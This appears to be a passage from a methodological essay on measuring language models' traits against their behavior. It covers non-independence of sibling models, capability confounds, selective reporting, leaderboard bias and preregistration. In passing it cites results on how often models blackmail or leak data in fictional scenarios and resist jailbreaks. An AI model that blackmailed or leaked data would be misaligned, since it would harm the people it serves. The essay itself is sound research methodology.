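Here *m* is the number of models per family, and ρx and ρy are the correlations between members of the same family on the trait score and on the behavior. Suppose the sample has 24 models in six families of four, and both within-family correlations are .7. The design effect is then 1 + 3 × .7 × .7 = 2.47, and the effective sample size is 24/2.47, or about ten models.

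If the 24 models amount to only ten independent ones, a correlation must reach about .63 to be significant at the 5% level. A researcher who treats all 24 as independent will use a threshold of about .40, which raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to roughly 25%.

The formula multiplies the two correlations, so family resemblance does little harm if it affects only one measure. If siblings have similar caution scores but unrelated refusal rates, the design effect is 1. The number of models per family also matters. At the same correlations of .7, Contreras's 25 models would count as about 17 independent models, because most developers contributed only one.

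The .7 is an assumption, and there is little direct evidence on trait scores. The best evidence on behavior comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared seven developers with at least three models each. After adjustment for general knowledge, the developer accounted for about 34% of the variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 57% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). If both within-family correlations were .5, the 24 models would count as about 14 independent models.

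Models from different developers aren't fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on that leaderboard and 7 on another. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even when they had different developers. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A researcher who sorted models into families by company name would count these two as independent.

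Models can also give the same wrong answer because some wrong answers are attractive to all of them. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this by estimating each question's difficulty and each wrong answer's attractiveness from the other models' responses. It still found significant dependence among 18 models from six families. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adjusted for the agreement expected from each model's accuracy and found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

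The evidence from open-ended writing is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models often give very similar answers to questions with no single right answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same prompt will look similar even if they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas passed the original study's similarity threshold. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the resemblance. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample of 15 models from three developers, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river.

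None of these studies measured how similar models are in self-reported caution, so they don't provide a value for ρx. But they suggest that an effective sample size calculated from company names alone is too large.

A *multilevel model* accounts for families by separately estimating the relationship between scores and behavior across families and within them. Grouping can make the within-family estimate more precise. In a simulation of 40 groups of ten, *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) reports that grouping multiplied the variance of an estimate by 7.9 when the predictor was the same for every member of a group, but reduced it to less than a quarter when the predictor varied only within groups.

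But six families are far fewer than 40. Cameron and Miller (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that standard corrections for grouped data still give too many false positives when there are few groups. Linguists face a similar problem because related languages resemble one another. In *Computational Typology* (2025), a multilevel model estimated the correlation between two grammatical features within language families at .50, but the plausible range was −.67 to .98. A researcher could instead keep one model per family, but with six models a correlation must exceed .81 to be significant.

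### Small models and general capability

Including small or old models widens the range of scores, which usually makes a relationship easier to detect. It also adds differences in general capability, which might affect both questionnaire answers and behavior. A weak model may agree with most statements about caution and may refuse harmless requests because it can't distinguish them from harmful ones.

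In the invented example below, the standard deviation within each group is 0.5 for caution and 2 percentage points for refusals.

| Models | Average caution score | Average refusal rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 large | 2.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 12 small | 3.5 | 8% | 0 |
| All 24 | 3.0 | 6% | .50 |

The correlation of .50 comes entirely from the difference between the groups. A buyer choosing among all 24 models could still use the caution score to predict refusals, but model size would predict them better, and the score would be useless among the large models.

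Mixing base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, with instruction-tuned models could have a similar effect. Han and colleagues report that instruction-tuned models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness than their base versions and about one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. They avoided this problem by using only instruction-tuned models to test whether traits predict behavior.

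The usual remedy is to measure capability *c* and calculate the *partial correlation*, the correlation that remains between caution and refusals after adjusting both for capability:

(rxy − rxc·ryc) / √[(1 − rxc²)(1 − ryc²)]

In the example, size correlates −.71 with both caution and refusals. The product of these two correlations is .50, which equals the correlation between caution and refusals, so the partial correlation controlling for size is zero.

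An imperfect measure of capability adjusts only partly for capability. If a benchmark captured 70% of the true variation in capability, the partial correlation in the example would be .23, even though caution and refusals have no direct link. The researcher also has to choose the benchmark, though this may matter less than the choice of a safety test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that those meant to measure the same capability rank models fairly consistently, while those meant to measure the same aspect of safety don't.

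How much capability distorts a correlation depends on the behavior. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that general knowledge correlated .84 with a score for cultural sensitivity. The correlation was .23 after each model's and each language's average was removed. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about .10 between users' ratings of models and the models' safety. Wang and colleagues found that general knowledge correlated positively with success on ordinary tasks (.60) but negatively with safety in the blackmail and leaking scenarios (−.44).

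These estimates also change with the sample of models. In Wang and colleagues' study, the correlation between a knowledge test and correctly labeling harmless records was .85 across the first nine models and .16 across 20. A researcher who had measured capability only in the first nine might have concluded that it explained most of the variation in this labeling.

### Reporting only the models where the link appears

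Restricting the study to large models would remove much of the difference in capability. But doing so after seeing the results gives the researcher another way to find a significant correlation. With 24 unrelated models and no true relationship, a researcher who would accept a significant correlation among all 24, the 12 large ones or the 12 small ones has about an 11% chance of finding one.

A claim that self-reports become valid at scale requires a test of the difference between the correlations for large and small models. Suppose the correlation is .60 among the large models, which is significant, and .20 among the small ones, which isn't. The difference is only about one standard error, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time, so the significant result among the large models isn't enough to support the claim.

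In Han and colleagues' study of 12 models, no more than half of the trait-behavior associations in the small Llama and Qwen models had the same direction as in people. The share was 64% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% in GPT-4o and 82% in Qwen3 235B, and only the last was statistically distinguishable from chance. If the 12 models were independent and none had any real alignment, the chance that at least one would stand out this way would still be about 26%. Readers can see that the 82% is one of 12 results because Han and colleagues reported every model, which would have been hidden if the paper had covered only the best three.

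Developers can also select a model before any researcher sees it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having users vote between two anonymous models' answers. Developers could test several versions privately and publish only the score of the version they released. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

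To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Some of the team work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the identical copies' scores differ by no more than the expected statistical noise. That is correct, but the bias comes from picking the higher of two noisy scores. With a standard error of about 10 points, as in this experiment, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high.

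The size of the advantage in practice is less certain. Singh and colleagues' paper gives inconsistent figures from its simulation, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. LMArena also argues that helping developers find their best version is a legitimate use of the site. This is a good defense of private testing, but the score used to choose a version remains a biased estimate of its quality until enough new votes replace the old ones.

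A researcher can produce the same bias by testing 40 models and reporting 25, and rerunning those 25 won't remove it.

### Fixing the list, and keeping to it

Vaccaro recommends naming every model before data collection and reporting results for all of them. The caution study could include, for example, the newest general-purpose chatbot from every developer whose models are available on a stated date. This rule would also limit the number of sibling models. It wouldn't make the sample random, and another researcher could defend a different rule, so the conclusion would still apply mainly to models like those listed.

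The list also needs rules for models that fail or become unavailable. Wang and colleagues excluded any model that gave valid answers to less than 90% of the items on one test. Such a rule is safest when it depends only on technical failures, but in the caution study a missing answer may be a refusal instead. Wang and colleagues wrote down their rules before each stage of data collection, but they planned later stages after seeing earlier results and had no independent time stamps, so they call all their analyses exploratory.

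Models can also become unavailable partway through a study. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to users without announcing it, while officially listing only 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or open-source, so the models that remained were not a random subset. If a model in the caution study becomes unavailable after answering the questionnaire, reporting it as missing is safer than replacing it with a successor, which would pair one model's questionnaire answers with another's behavior.

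Researchers can then check how much the missing models could change the result. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of .72 between scores on a harmful-task test and resistance to jailbreaks, after adjusting for general knowledge, but two models could not complete the test. They tried every possible pair of scores for the two models, and the correlation stayed between .46 and .78. But when they gave both models high safety scores and accounted for similarity between models from the same developer, the uncertainty interval included zero.

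An update is harder to notice because a provider may change a model without changing its name. Vaccaro advises recording the exact version and the date of access. Running the questionnaire and the refusal task close together in time, in random order across models, reduces the risk of an update between them. If the provider still announces an update between the two, a rule written beforehand can require the researcher to repeat both measures on the new version or exclude the model, regardless of its scores.

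## What does preregistration do, and has it worked in psychology?

Preregistration puts a public date on a researcher's plan. A rule written beforehand reassures readers only if they can check when the researcher wrote it. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) describes preregistration as freezing decisions before seeing the data, and ideally before collecting them.

A dated plan separates *confirmatory* analyses, which test a prediction fixed in advance, from *exploratory* ones. Suppose the plan for the caution study is to correlate caution scores with refusal rates across all 25 models. The researcher then discovers the model whose provider's safety filter blocks many requests, and wants to exclude it. The researcher still can, but readers can compare the paper with the plan, so the paper should report the planned correlation for all 25 models and label the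 .43 for the other 24 as exploratory. A better plan would have included a rule about filters, such as excluding any model whose provider blocks more than 5% of requests. The researcher would then have to exclude such a model even if it were close to the trend line.

A plan can also make the p-value meaningful again. Gelman and Loken asked which analysis the researcher would have run if the data had been different. A detailed plan specifies that analysis in advance, and if the researcher follows the plan, the planned test has its stated 5% false-positive rate.

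Preregistration doesn't control which results journals publish. Suppose 100 teams preregister a test of a relationship that doesn't exist, and all follow their plans. About five will get a significant result. If journals publish those five and only ten of the other 95, a third of the published studies will be false positives.

### Registered reports

A *registered report* deals with this problem by having reviewers assess the hypotheses and methods before data collection. If the journal approves the plan, it agrees to publish the findings whatever they are, provided the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers can also point out a weak measure or a missing exclusion rule while the researchers can still fix it. An ordinary preregistration needs no review. For example, Claesen and colleagues note that nobody reviewed the plans behind the badges that *Psychological Science* awarded to preregistered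 papers.

The journal *Cortex* was the first to accept registered reports, in 2013, and the Center for Open Science began offering badges for preregistration the next year, according to The Transmitter's neuroscience newsletter, *Null and Noteworthy*. Ordinary preregistration then spread quickly. Bakker reports in *Improving the Quality and Specificity of Preregistration* that the number of plans on the center's public repository rose from 38 in 2012 to 36,675 by the end of 2019.

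### Do preregistered studies report fewer positive results?

If preregistration reduces false positives, preregistered studies should support their hypotheses less often than other studies, and registered reports do. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. Counting partial support as support, they found that the first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

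Simple arithmetic suggests that the 96% is too high to be an honest success rate. If researchers reported every test, the share of positive results would be

share positive = *t* × power + (1 − *t*) × .05

Here *t* is the proportion of hypotheses that are true, and power is the chance of detecting a real effect. If half of the hypotheses were true and power was 80%, about 43% of the results would be positive, which is close to the figure for registered reports. For 96% to be positive, about 96% of the hypotheses would have to be true, even if no study missed a real effect. Counting partial support as a positive result lowers this requirement somewhat, but selective publication, flexible analysis or both probably raised the share of positive results.

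The gap of 52 percentage points may still be larger than the effect of the format itself. Researchers may choose a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis, for example to replicate a disputed finding, because the journal will publish a null result. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports to two ordinary papers and also found a lower rate of supported hypotheses in the registered reports. The matching doesn't account for researchers' reasons for choosing a format, and O'Mahony says the causal effect needs further research.

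The evidence for ordinary preregistration is weaker. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others that cited similar literature and appeared in the same year. They found no difference in the share of positive results, according to *Olmo van den Akker*, a summary of his doctoral research from the Dutch graduate school IOPS. The comparison excluded registered reports.

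| | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Share of results that were positive | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size (as a transformed correlation) | .29 | .36 |
| Studies with a power analysis | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |

The difference in effect size was not statistically significant, but the differences in the last two rows were, and they matter. A power analysis calculates the sample size a study needs to detect the expected effect. If the true correlation is .20, increasing the sample from 116 to 216 participants raises the chance of detecting it from about 58% to 84%.

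The nearly equal shares of positive results are harder to interpret, because the researchers had to count results differently in the two groups. For preregistered studies, they took the first result that matched each hypothesis in the plan. Other studies had no plan, so the researchers counted every result except checks and tests labeled as exploratory. Many of those results were probably secondary ones that the authors had less reason to make significant. Including them lowers the share for ordinary studies and could hide a real benefit of preregistration. It may also explain why the 68% is so far below the 96% that Scheel and colleagues found by looking only at first hypotheses.

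Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found fewer positive results in preregistered papers than in others (64% against 79%), but their preregistered group included registered reports, which journals commit to publishing before the results are known. That commitment could explain part of the difference.

None of these comparisons assigned researchers to preregister at random. People who choose to preregister may be more careful to begin with, which would make the practice look better than it is. They may also test riskier hypotheses, which would lower their success rate even if preregistration itself had no effect. Defenders can reply that part of the case for preregistration doesn't depend on such comparisons. Simmons and colleagues' simulations show that choosing among analyses raises the false-positive rate, so a researcher who would otherwise have done this will get fewer false positives by sticking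 to one planned test. The comparisons are needed to find out how often preregistration changes what researchers do.

### Do researchers follow their plans?

Claesen and colleagues examined all 23 papers that earned a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017, which had 38 preregistered plans in total. They could not be sure they had found the final version of four plans. Seven more lacked basic information, and six of those did not include a statistical analysis.

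That left 27 studies to compare with their plans. Two followed their plans completely, and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 (89%) had at least one departure that the authors did not fully disclose. The table shows the three parts of the plan where departures were most common.

| Part of the plan | Followed | All departures disclosed | Some departures undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
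| Exclusion criteria | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Many of these departures may have been harmless. Claesen and colleagues counted any clear discrepancy, including apparent copying errors in a plan, and did not test whether the departures changed the conclusions. But they gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was too vague to contradict the paper. The papers they studied were the first to earn the badge, and their authors had little experience with preregistration.

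One of the studies shows how to depart from a plan openly. It excluded eight people under a planned rule and four more who had clearly not followed the instructions. It reported that the second exclusion wasn't planned and that including the four people did not change the results. The researcher in the caution study could report the model with the safety filter in the same way.

Later evidence from brain-wave research is similar. The Transmitter reports that Peter Clayson and colleagues found 385 preregistrations and registered reports, 92 of which had led to published papers. Only 15 of the 92 followed their plans completely, and on average the papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered. Clayson suspects the cause is lack of time rather than dishonesty, and says nobody really knows how much many of these departures affect the results. The other 293 registrations are also useful,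 because they show readers that researchers planned studies that have not been published.

A vague plan is easy to follow because it rules out little. "We will test whether caution predicts refusals, after excluding outliers" would permit all 120 specifications in the earlier example, and a researcher could report the best of them without departing from the plan. The usual remedy is a template with a separate entry for each decision. In Van den Akker's research, more comprehensive templates produced plans that other researchers could carry out more easily. Reviewers of a registered report can also send back a vague plan, whereas readers of an ordinary preregistered paper have to open the plan and judge it themselves.

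### A retraction over preregistration claims

In "High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable" (*Nature Human Behaviour*, November 2023), Protzko and colleagues reported that 16 effects replicated at a high rate, and credited practices such as preregistration, large samples and open methods. The director of the Center for Open Science was a co-author, and the center announced the paper under the title *The Reforms Are Working*.

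Bak-Coleman and Devezer, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, pointed out that the project had not originally set out to measure replicability, and that the team had not preregistered its analyses of replicability, although its paper said it had. The project originally set out to study the decline effect, in which a finding gets weaker as researchers keep testing it. The critics also objected that the study couldn't show whether the rigorous practices had caused the high replication rate. They found that the paper's measure of replicability differed from earlier definitions in three ways, as the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2023) explains in *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*.

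The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. The reasons in the retraction notice include the missing preregistration and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" (quoted in Hullman, 2024, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*). Hullman, a reviewer in the investigation, looked for the preregistrations the paper claimed for its pilot studies and found only a handful. The authors responded, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors" (quoted in Hill, 2024, *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*).

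The retraction removes one piece of evidence that rigorous practices raise replication rates, but it isn't evidence that they fail. Critics could prove the discrepancy because the project's plans and files were public, but checking them was slow and depended on volunteers. Two reviewers had complained before publication about missing details of the pilot studies. Gelman, commenting on Hullman's post, wrote that many published papers have similar faults and that journals rarely retract them.

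When a language-model study is described as "preregistered" in its abstract, a reader still needs to check that the plan includes the reported correlation, with the same questionnaire, measure of refusals and models.

### Seventy-eight links between personality and life outcomes

Most correlations between human personality traits and life outcomes have held up under strict testing, though critics of trait questionnaires might expect otherwise. Soto (2019), in *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?*, preregistered replications of 78 published links between the Big Five and outcomes such as job performance, relationship satisfaction and criminal behavior. The links came from a review published in 2006, so earlier research had already fixed the trait, the outcome and the expected direction of each.

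More than 6,100 US adults in four online samples completed a 60-item personality questionnaire and about half of the outcome measures. The typical test had 1,504 participants, enough for about a 97% chance of detecting a correlation of just .10.

Soto found that 87% of the replication attempts were significant in the expected direction. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the large project mentioned earlier, found that 55% of 274 individual claims replicated. The effects in Soto's project were typically 77% as strong as the originals, so an original correlation of .26 would shrink to about .20. The preregistered tests confirmed most of the links but suggested that the published literature had overstated their strength.

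Soto's second preregistered analysis, *Do Links Between Personality and Life Outcomes Generalize?* (2020), covered 83 outcomes in the same data. Of 293 links that were at least .10 and significant for men, women or both, only 11% differed meaningfully between the sexes, and none was meaningful for both sexes but in opposite directions. Adjusting for the other four traits substantially weakened many of the links, so a researcher who could decide on that adjustment after seeing the results would have considerable freedom. Soto had already used the data for the first project, so the second plan shows only that he fixed the new analyses before running them.

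Soto's results are less encouraging for criterion tasks than they look because both the traits and the outcomes were self-reported. Common method bias could therefore have strengthened the links between them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Most Links Between Personality Traits and Life Outcomes Are Replicable, Study Shows*, Soto notes that the replicated effects tended to be larger when the original study had also used self-reports. The project is thus more like the studies in which language models' questionnaire answers predicted their answers to other questionnaires than like a test of refusals.

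Longitudinal research partly answers this concern. Beck and Jackson (2021), in *A Mega-Analysis of Personality Prediction*, preregistered a study of 171,395 people in ten long-running surveys. Personality predicted health, social, work and other outcomes measured later, so a person's mood on the day of a single survey can't explain the results.

Another important difference between psychology and language-model research is sample size. Suppose 78 links between models' traits and behavior were all real, each with a correlation of .20. Preregistered tests on 25 models would find only 12 or 13 of them. Even a long series of null results from such studies would be weak evidence that models' traits don't predict behavior.

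### A plan for a poor measure

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues (2020) reject two arguments for preregistration. The first is that it solves statistical problems such as the error rate across many tests. They reply that a test is informative only if the statistical model matches the theory, and that better statistics do little good when the match is poor. The second is that writing a plan makes researchers think harder about their theories and methods, which they see little reason to expect.

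The caution study shows why the objection is serious. Suppose the researcher preregisters a caution scale with no reverse-keyed items and finds a correlation of −.45 with refusals, as predicted. The models with high scores may be agreeing with every statement, and a model that does that may also go along with any request. If so, the scale measured agreement and the result is not evidence about caution, even though the researcher followed the plan and the p-value is correct. Balancing the scoring key would help with this problem, which a stricter plan would leave in place.

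In *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile*, Nosek, Beck and colleagues argue that preregistration clarifies which analyses researchers planned and gives a more accurate picture of the uncertainty by reducing flexibility that researchers don't notice. They don't present it as a substitute for judgment, and they say that planning decisions before the analysis takes practice.

The two positions are partly compatible, since a correct error rate is worth having even if it doesn't establish what a scale measures. They conflict over whether error rates matter when theory determines the comparison. Lakens (2025) quotes Szollosi and colleagues as arguing that statistical problems then become irrelevant. If a theory allowed only one questionnaire, one measure of refusals and one direction, a researcher would have little left to choose. No theory of caution in language models is that specific. Existing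 theory could predict a positive or a negative correlation, and at least four measures of cautious behavior are defensible, so a preregistered plan is more useful for controlling false positives than it would be under a stronger theory.

In a comment on Hullman's post, Gelman describes an indirect benefit of preregistration. It makes strong-looking results harder to get from a bad study, which gives researchers less reason to run one, though it doesn't turn a bad study into a good one. A researcher with a very noisy caution scale who can try 120 specifications has a fair chance of finding something to publish. With only one planned test, the same researcher will probably get a null result, so improving the scale becomes the better strategy.

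## What must be fixed in advance when the subjects are language models?

A psychologist can usually show that a plan came before the data, because nobody had taken part in the study when the plan was written. A released language model can be tested at any time, so a researcher could give 25 models the caution questionnaire and the harmless requests on Monday, write a plan on Tuesday that predicts the correlation already found, and collect the official data on Wednesday. FORRT's open-science glossary entry *PARKing* defines this practice as preregistering after the results are known and classes it as a questionable research practice or even misconduct.

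A researcher can find a correlation on Monday, preregister it on Tuesday, and collect the registered data on Wednesday. Psychologists who do this have to recruit new people for the registered study, and a chance result will usually disappear in the new sample. With language models, the subjects are the same both times, so Wednesday's correlation will be almost identical to Monday's even if it arose by luck. The statement "we have not yet collected any data for this study" can therefore be literally true on Tuesday but give readers very little information.

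Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, found only four papers in their field's main archive that mentioned preregistration. They wrote lists of preregistration questions for several types of study and argued that researchers can still preregister when the standard test sets are already public, as long as the systems' outputs and scores don't exist yet. That condition works for a team about to train a new system. But a researcher can get outputs from a commercial chatbot in seconds, and readers can't check whether the researcher already had them when preregistering.

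### Vaccaro's checklist and template

Vaccaro (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) lists 31 researcher degrees of freedom in experiments on AI systems. The table uses Vaccaro's grouping and gives one example of each kind from the caution study.

| Category | Number | Example in the caution study |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the models | 5 | How much text a model may generate before it answers |
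| Setting up their environment | 5 | Whether a model remembers earlier questions |
| Writing the prompts | 5 | Whether the instruction comes before or after the statement |
| Designing the experiment | 3 | How many harmless requests to send |
| Processing the responses | 4 | How often to retry after an error |
| Analyzing the data | 6 | Whether to average over requests or over topics |
| Reporting | 3 | Whether to mention pilot runs |

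A checklist is useful because researchers can't register a decision they don't notice making. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* cites a study in which medical researchers running a preregistered trial in the Netherlands made some decisions without considering any alternative. The length limit on a model's answer is easy to overlook because it looks like a technical detail, but a model that reaches the limit before finishing its reasoning may return no rating.

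Vaccaro's preregistration template has entries for these choices. Researchers give the exact version of each model and, for open-weight models, the exact file and any compression. They copy every prompt word for word. They record the temperature and other generation settings, the rules for reading answers, and how they will handle refusals. If an LLM judge scores the responses, they specify its version and prompt and how they will handle disagreements.

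The template also has an entry for pilot runs, where researchers state how many prompts they tried, which models they used and whether the results influenced the hypothesis. Trying 15 prompts is often normal when designing a study, but readers need to know about it because the registered prompt may be the one that happened to give the expected result. Researchers also confirm that they have not begun collecting data.

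Some decisions have to wait for pilot results, so the template allows *staged* plans with rules written beforehand. Vaccaro gives the example of switching to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. In the caution study, the researcher could commit to using a second, more provocative set of harmless requests if the pilot models refuse fewer than 1% of the first set.

Machine-learning researchers might object that they already publish their code and anyone can rerun an experiment cheaply. Vaccaro replies that published code reproduces only the final version of the experiment and doesn't reveal the versions the researchers abandoned. Reviewers would also have to look for those versions themselves, and they have little time and would have to pay for the runs.

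The objection that a researcher can search first and register afterwards is harder to answer. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about their pilots, but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier. This is plausible for a team whose members could contradict one another, but weaker for one person with a script. Vaccaro also points out that reviewers of published studies register their plans even though their data already exist. Those registrations have the same weakness, since nobody can prove that the reviewers hadn't already read the studies. The template is therefore most useful to honest researchers, who might otherwise drift from one analysis to another without noticing. Vaccaro's paper doesn't test whether using the template changes what researchers report.

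### A registration for the caution study

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends choosing one or a few primary tests in advance and classifying the rest as exploratory. A plan for the caution study could have one primary test and look like this:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Models with higher caution scores refuse more harmless requests. |
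| Models | The newest general-purpose chatbot from each of 25 named developers, with exact version identifiers |
| Trait score | A 16-item caution scale with 8 reverse-keyed items (*x* becomes 6 − *x*). The researcher presents each item in a new conversation, using five instructions six times each, and averages the 480 answers. |
| Criterion task | 962 requests from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest, each sent once in a new conversation without a system prompt |
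| Refusal rate | ½(*a*/*n* + *b*/*m*), where *a* and *b* are the direct and indirect refusals in the two collections, and *n* and *m* are the responses received |
| Judge | One named model version with a fixed prompt. Two people who don't know which model wrote a response also label every response that the judge calls a refusal, plus 50 others per model. The majority label is final. |
| Missing answers | One retry after a technical error and none after a refusal. Questionnaire refusals count as missing. |
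| Exclusions | Any model with more than 10% of its questionnaire answers missing, or whose provider's filter blocks more than 5% of the requests. The researcher doesn't replace excluded models. |
| Primary test | The ordinary correlation across models, tested one-sided at the 5% level |
| Smallest correlation of interest | .50 |
| Success | A correlation significantly above zero (about .34 or higher with 25 models) |
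| Failure | A correlation significantly below .50 (about .20 or lower with 25 models) |
| Pilot runs | Eight instructions tried on three older models that are not in the sample. Nobody on the team has given the scale or the requests to a listed model. |

Many of these entries could reasonably be different. A rank correlation would be less sensitive to one extreme model, and counting only direct refusals would make the judge's task easier. The researcher can report these alternatives as exploratory analyses. The one-sided test is legitimate because the researcher registers the predicted sign before seeing the data.

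The *smallest correlation of interest* is the weakest relationship that would still matter for the study's purpose. Without one, a null result can't count against the prediction, because the researcher can always say the true correlation was too small to detect. A value of .50 suits a buyer who wants to use the questionnaire instead of a refusal test. At .50, differences in caution scores would account for a quarter of the variation in refusal rates. Sending the harmless requests is cheap, so a questionnaire with a much weaker correlation would not be worth using.

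The two thresholds come from Fisher's transformation. With 25 models, the standard error is .213, and the margin for a one-sided test is 1.645 standard errors, or .351. On the transformed scale, a correlation of .34 is that far above zero, and one of .20 is that far below .50. A correlation between .20 and .34 is inconclusive. The table shows how often each outcome would occur.

| True correlation | Success | Inconclusive | Failure |
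|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 13% | 82% |
| .20 | 24% | 27% | 49% |
| .50 | 82% | 13% | 5% |

Success would show that the correlation is positive, but not that it is as high as .50. A psychologist who wanted to know whether caution is linked to refusals at all might choose .20 as the smallest correlation of interest. That study would need about 154 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .20, and the same chance of ruling it out if the true correlation were zero.

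The researcher may not have a finished scale when planning begins. Lin suggests first registering a plan for developing and checking the questionnaire, then filing an update for the final experiment before the main data collection. Lin also suggests replacing the fixed number of repetitions with repeating the questionnaire until the average is precise enough, for example until its 95% confidence interval is no wider than ±0.2 on a 5-point scale. This stopping rule is safe because it doesn't depend on the refusal rates.

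Even a complete plan leaves the researcher free to choose the design. Maziarz argues that journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, so researchers have a reason to register whichever design is likely to produce a difference. Maziarz calls choosing a design this way "pre-hacking". For example, a researcher who had read that questionnaires predict written advice but not lottery choices could register a lottery as the criterion and expect a null result. The researcher would have described the plan honestly and calculated the p-value correctly, but the choice of task would have largely determined the conclusion.

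### Testing on a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose a way to check that a study was registered before its data were collected. The researcher develops the experiment on current models, then registers the full procedure and a rule that specifies which future models are eligible. The confirmatory test uses the first eligible model released after registration. Unless the researcher had early access to that model, its release date proves that the plan came before the data.

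The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming model families, setting limits on criteria such as price or benchmark scores, and deciding beforehand how to handle a new family. The plan also needs a rule for abandoning a model that gives too many unusable answers. In their study, they discarded a model's results if more than half of its outputs were invalid, and one of the 20 models produced no usable results.

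Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no true effect, using 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One was the task described earlier, in which models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-written. In the other, models read what a person ate on two consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. They imagined a researcher who wanted to show that a diet program between the two days had worked. There was no program, and in the full data set the second day was lower in calories half the time.

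They ran each task in 11 configurations that varied the prompt and settings. A configuration counted as "hacked" if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the food diaries. They then checked whether the same configuration also produced the false effect on the next model released.

| Task | Hacked results | Failed to carry over to the next model |
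|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, GPT 5.4, did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

A researcher who registered on a random day in the period Thomas and colleagues studied would have waited a median of only about ten days for the next eligible release. The protocol also seems to miss few additional effects. When they resampled the diaries to create a true effect, a test on the next model confirmed it about as often as a second measurement on the same model did.

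### Would the false results have disappeared anyway?

The figure of 73% for the food diaries is less impressive than it looks. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time:

P(X ≥ 53) = Σₖ₌₅₃¹⁰⁰ C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ .31

If the next model also guessed, about 69% of the hacked results would fail to carry over, for no reason except chance.

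Real models don't guess on every pair, and their accuracy makes a false effect somewhat less likely. The second day was lower in 49 of the 100 pairs, so a model that judged 80% of them correctly would reach 53% about 22% of the time. In Thomas and colleagues' published results, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) reached 53%. If a hacked result on one model were unrelated to the result on the next, about 76% of hacked results would fail to carry over. The observed rate, 73%, is close to that, so most of the hacked diary results may have been noise.

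Thomas and colleagues chose a low threshold to make small shifts visible with only 100 items. They note that statistical significance would require 59%. Only two of the 184 results reached that level, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and neither configuration reached it on the next model. The diary task therefore contains very little p-hacking in the usual sense and can't show much about how well the protocol stops it.

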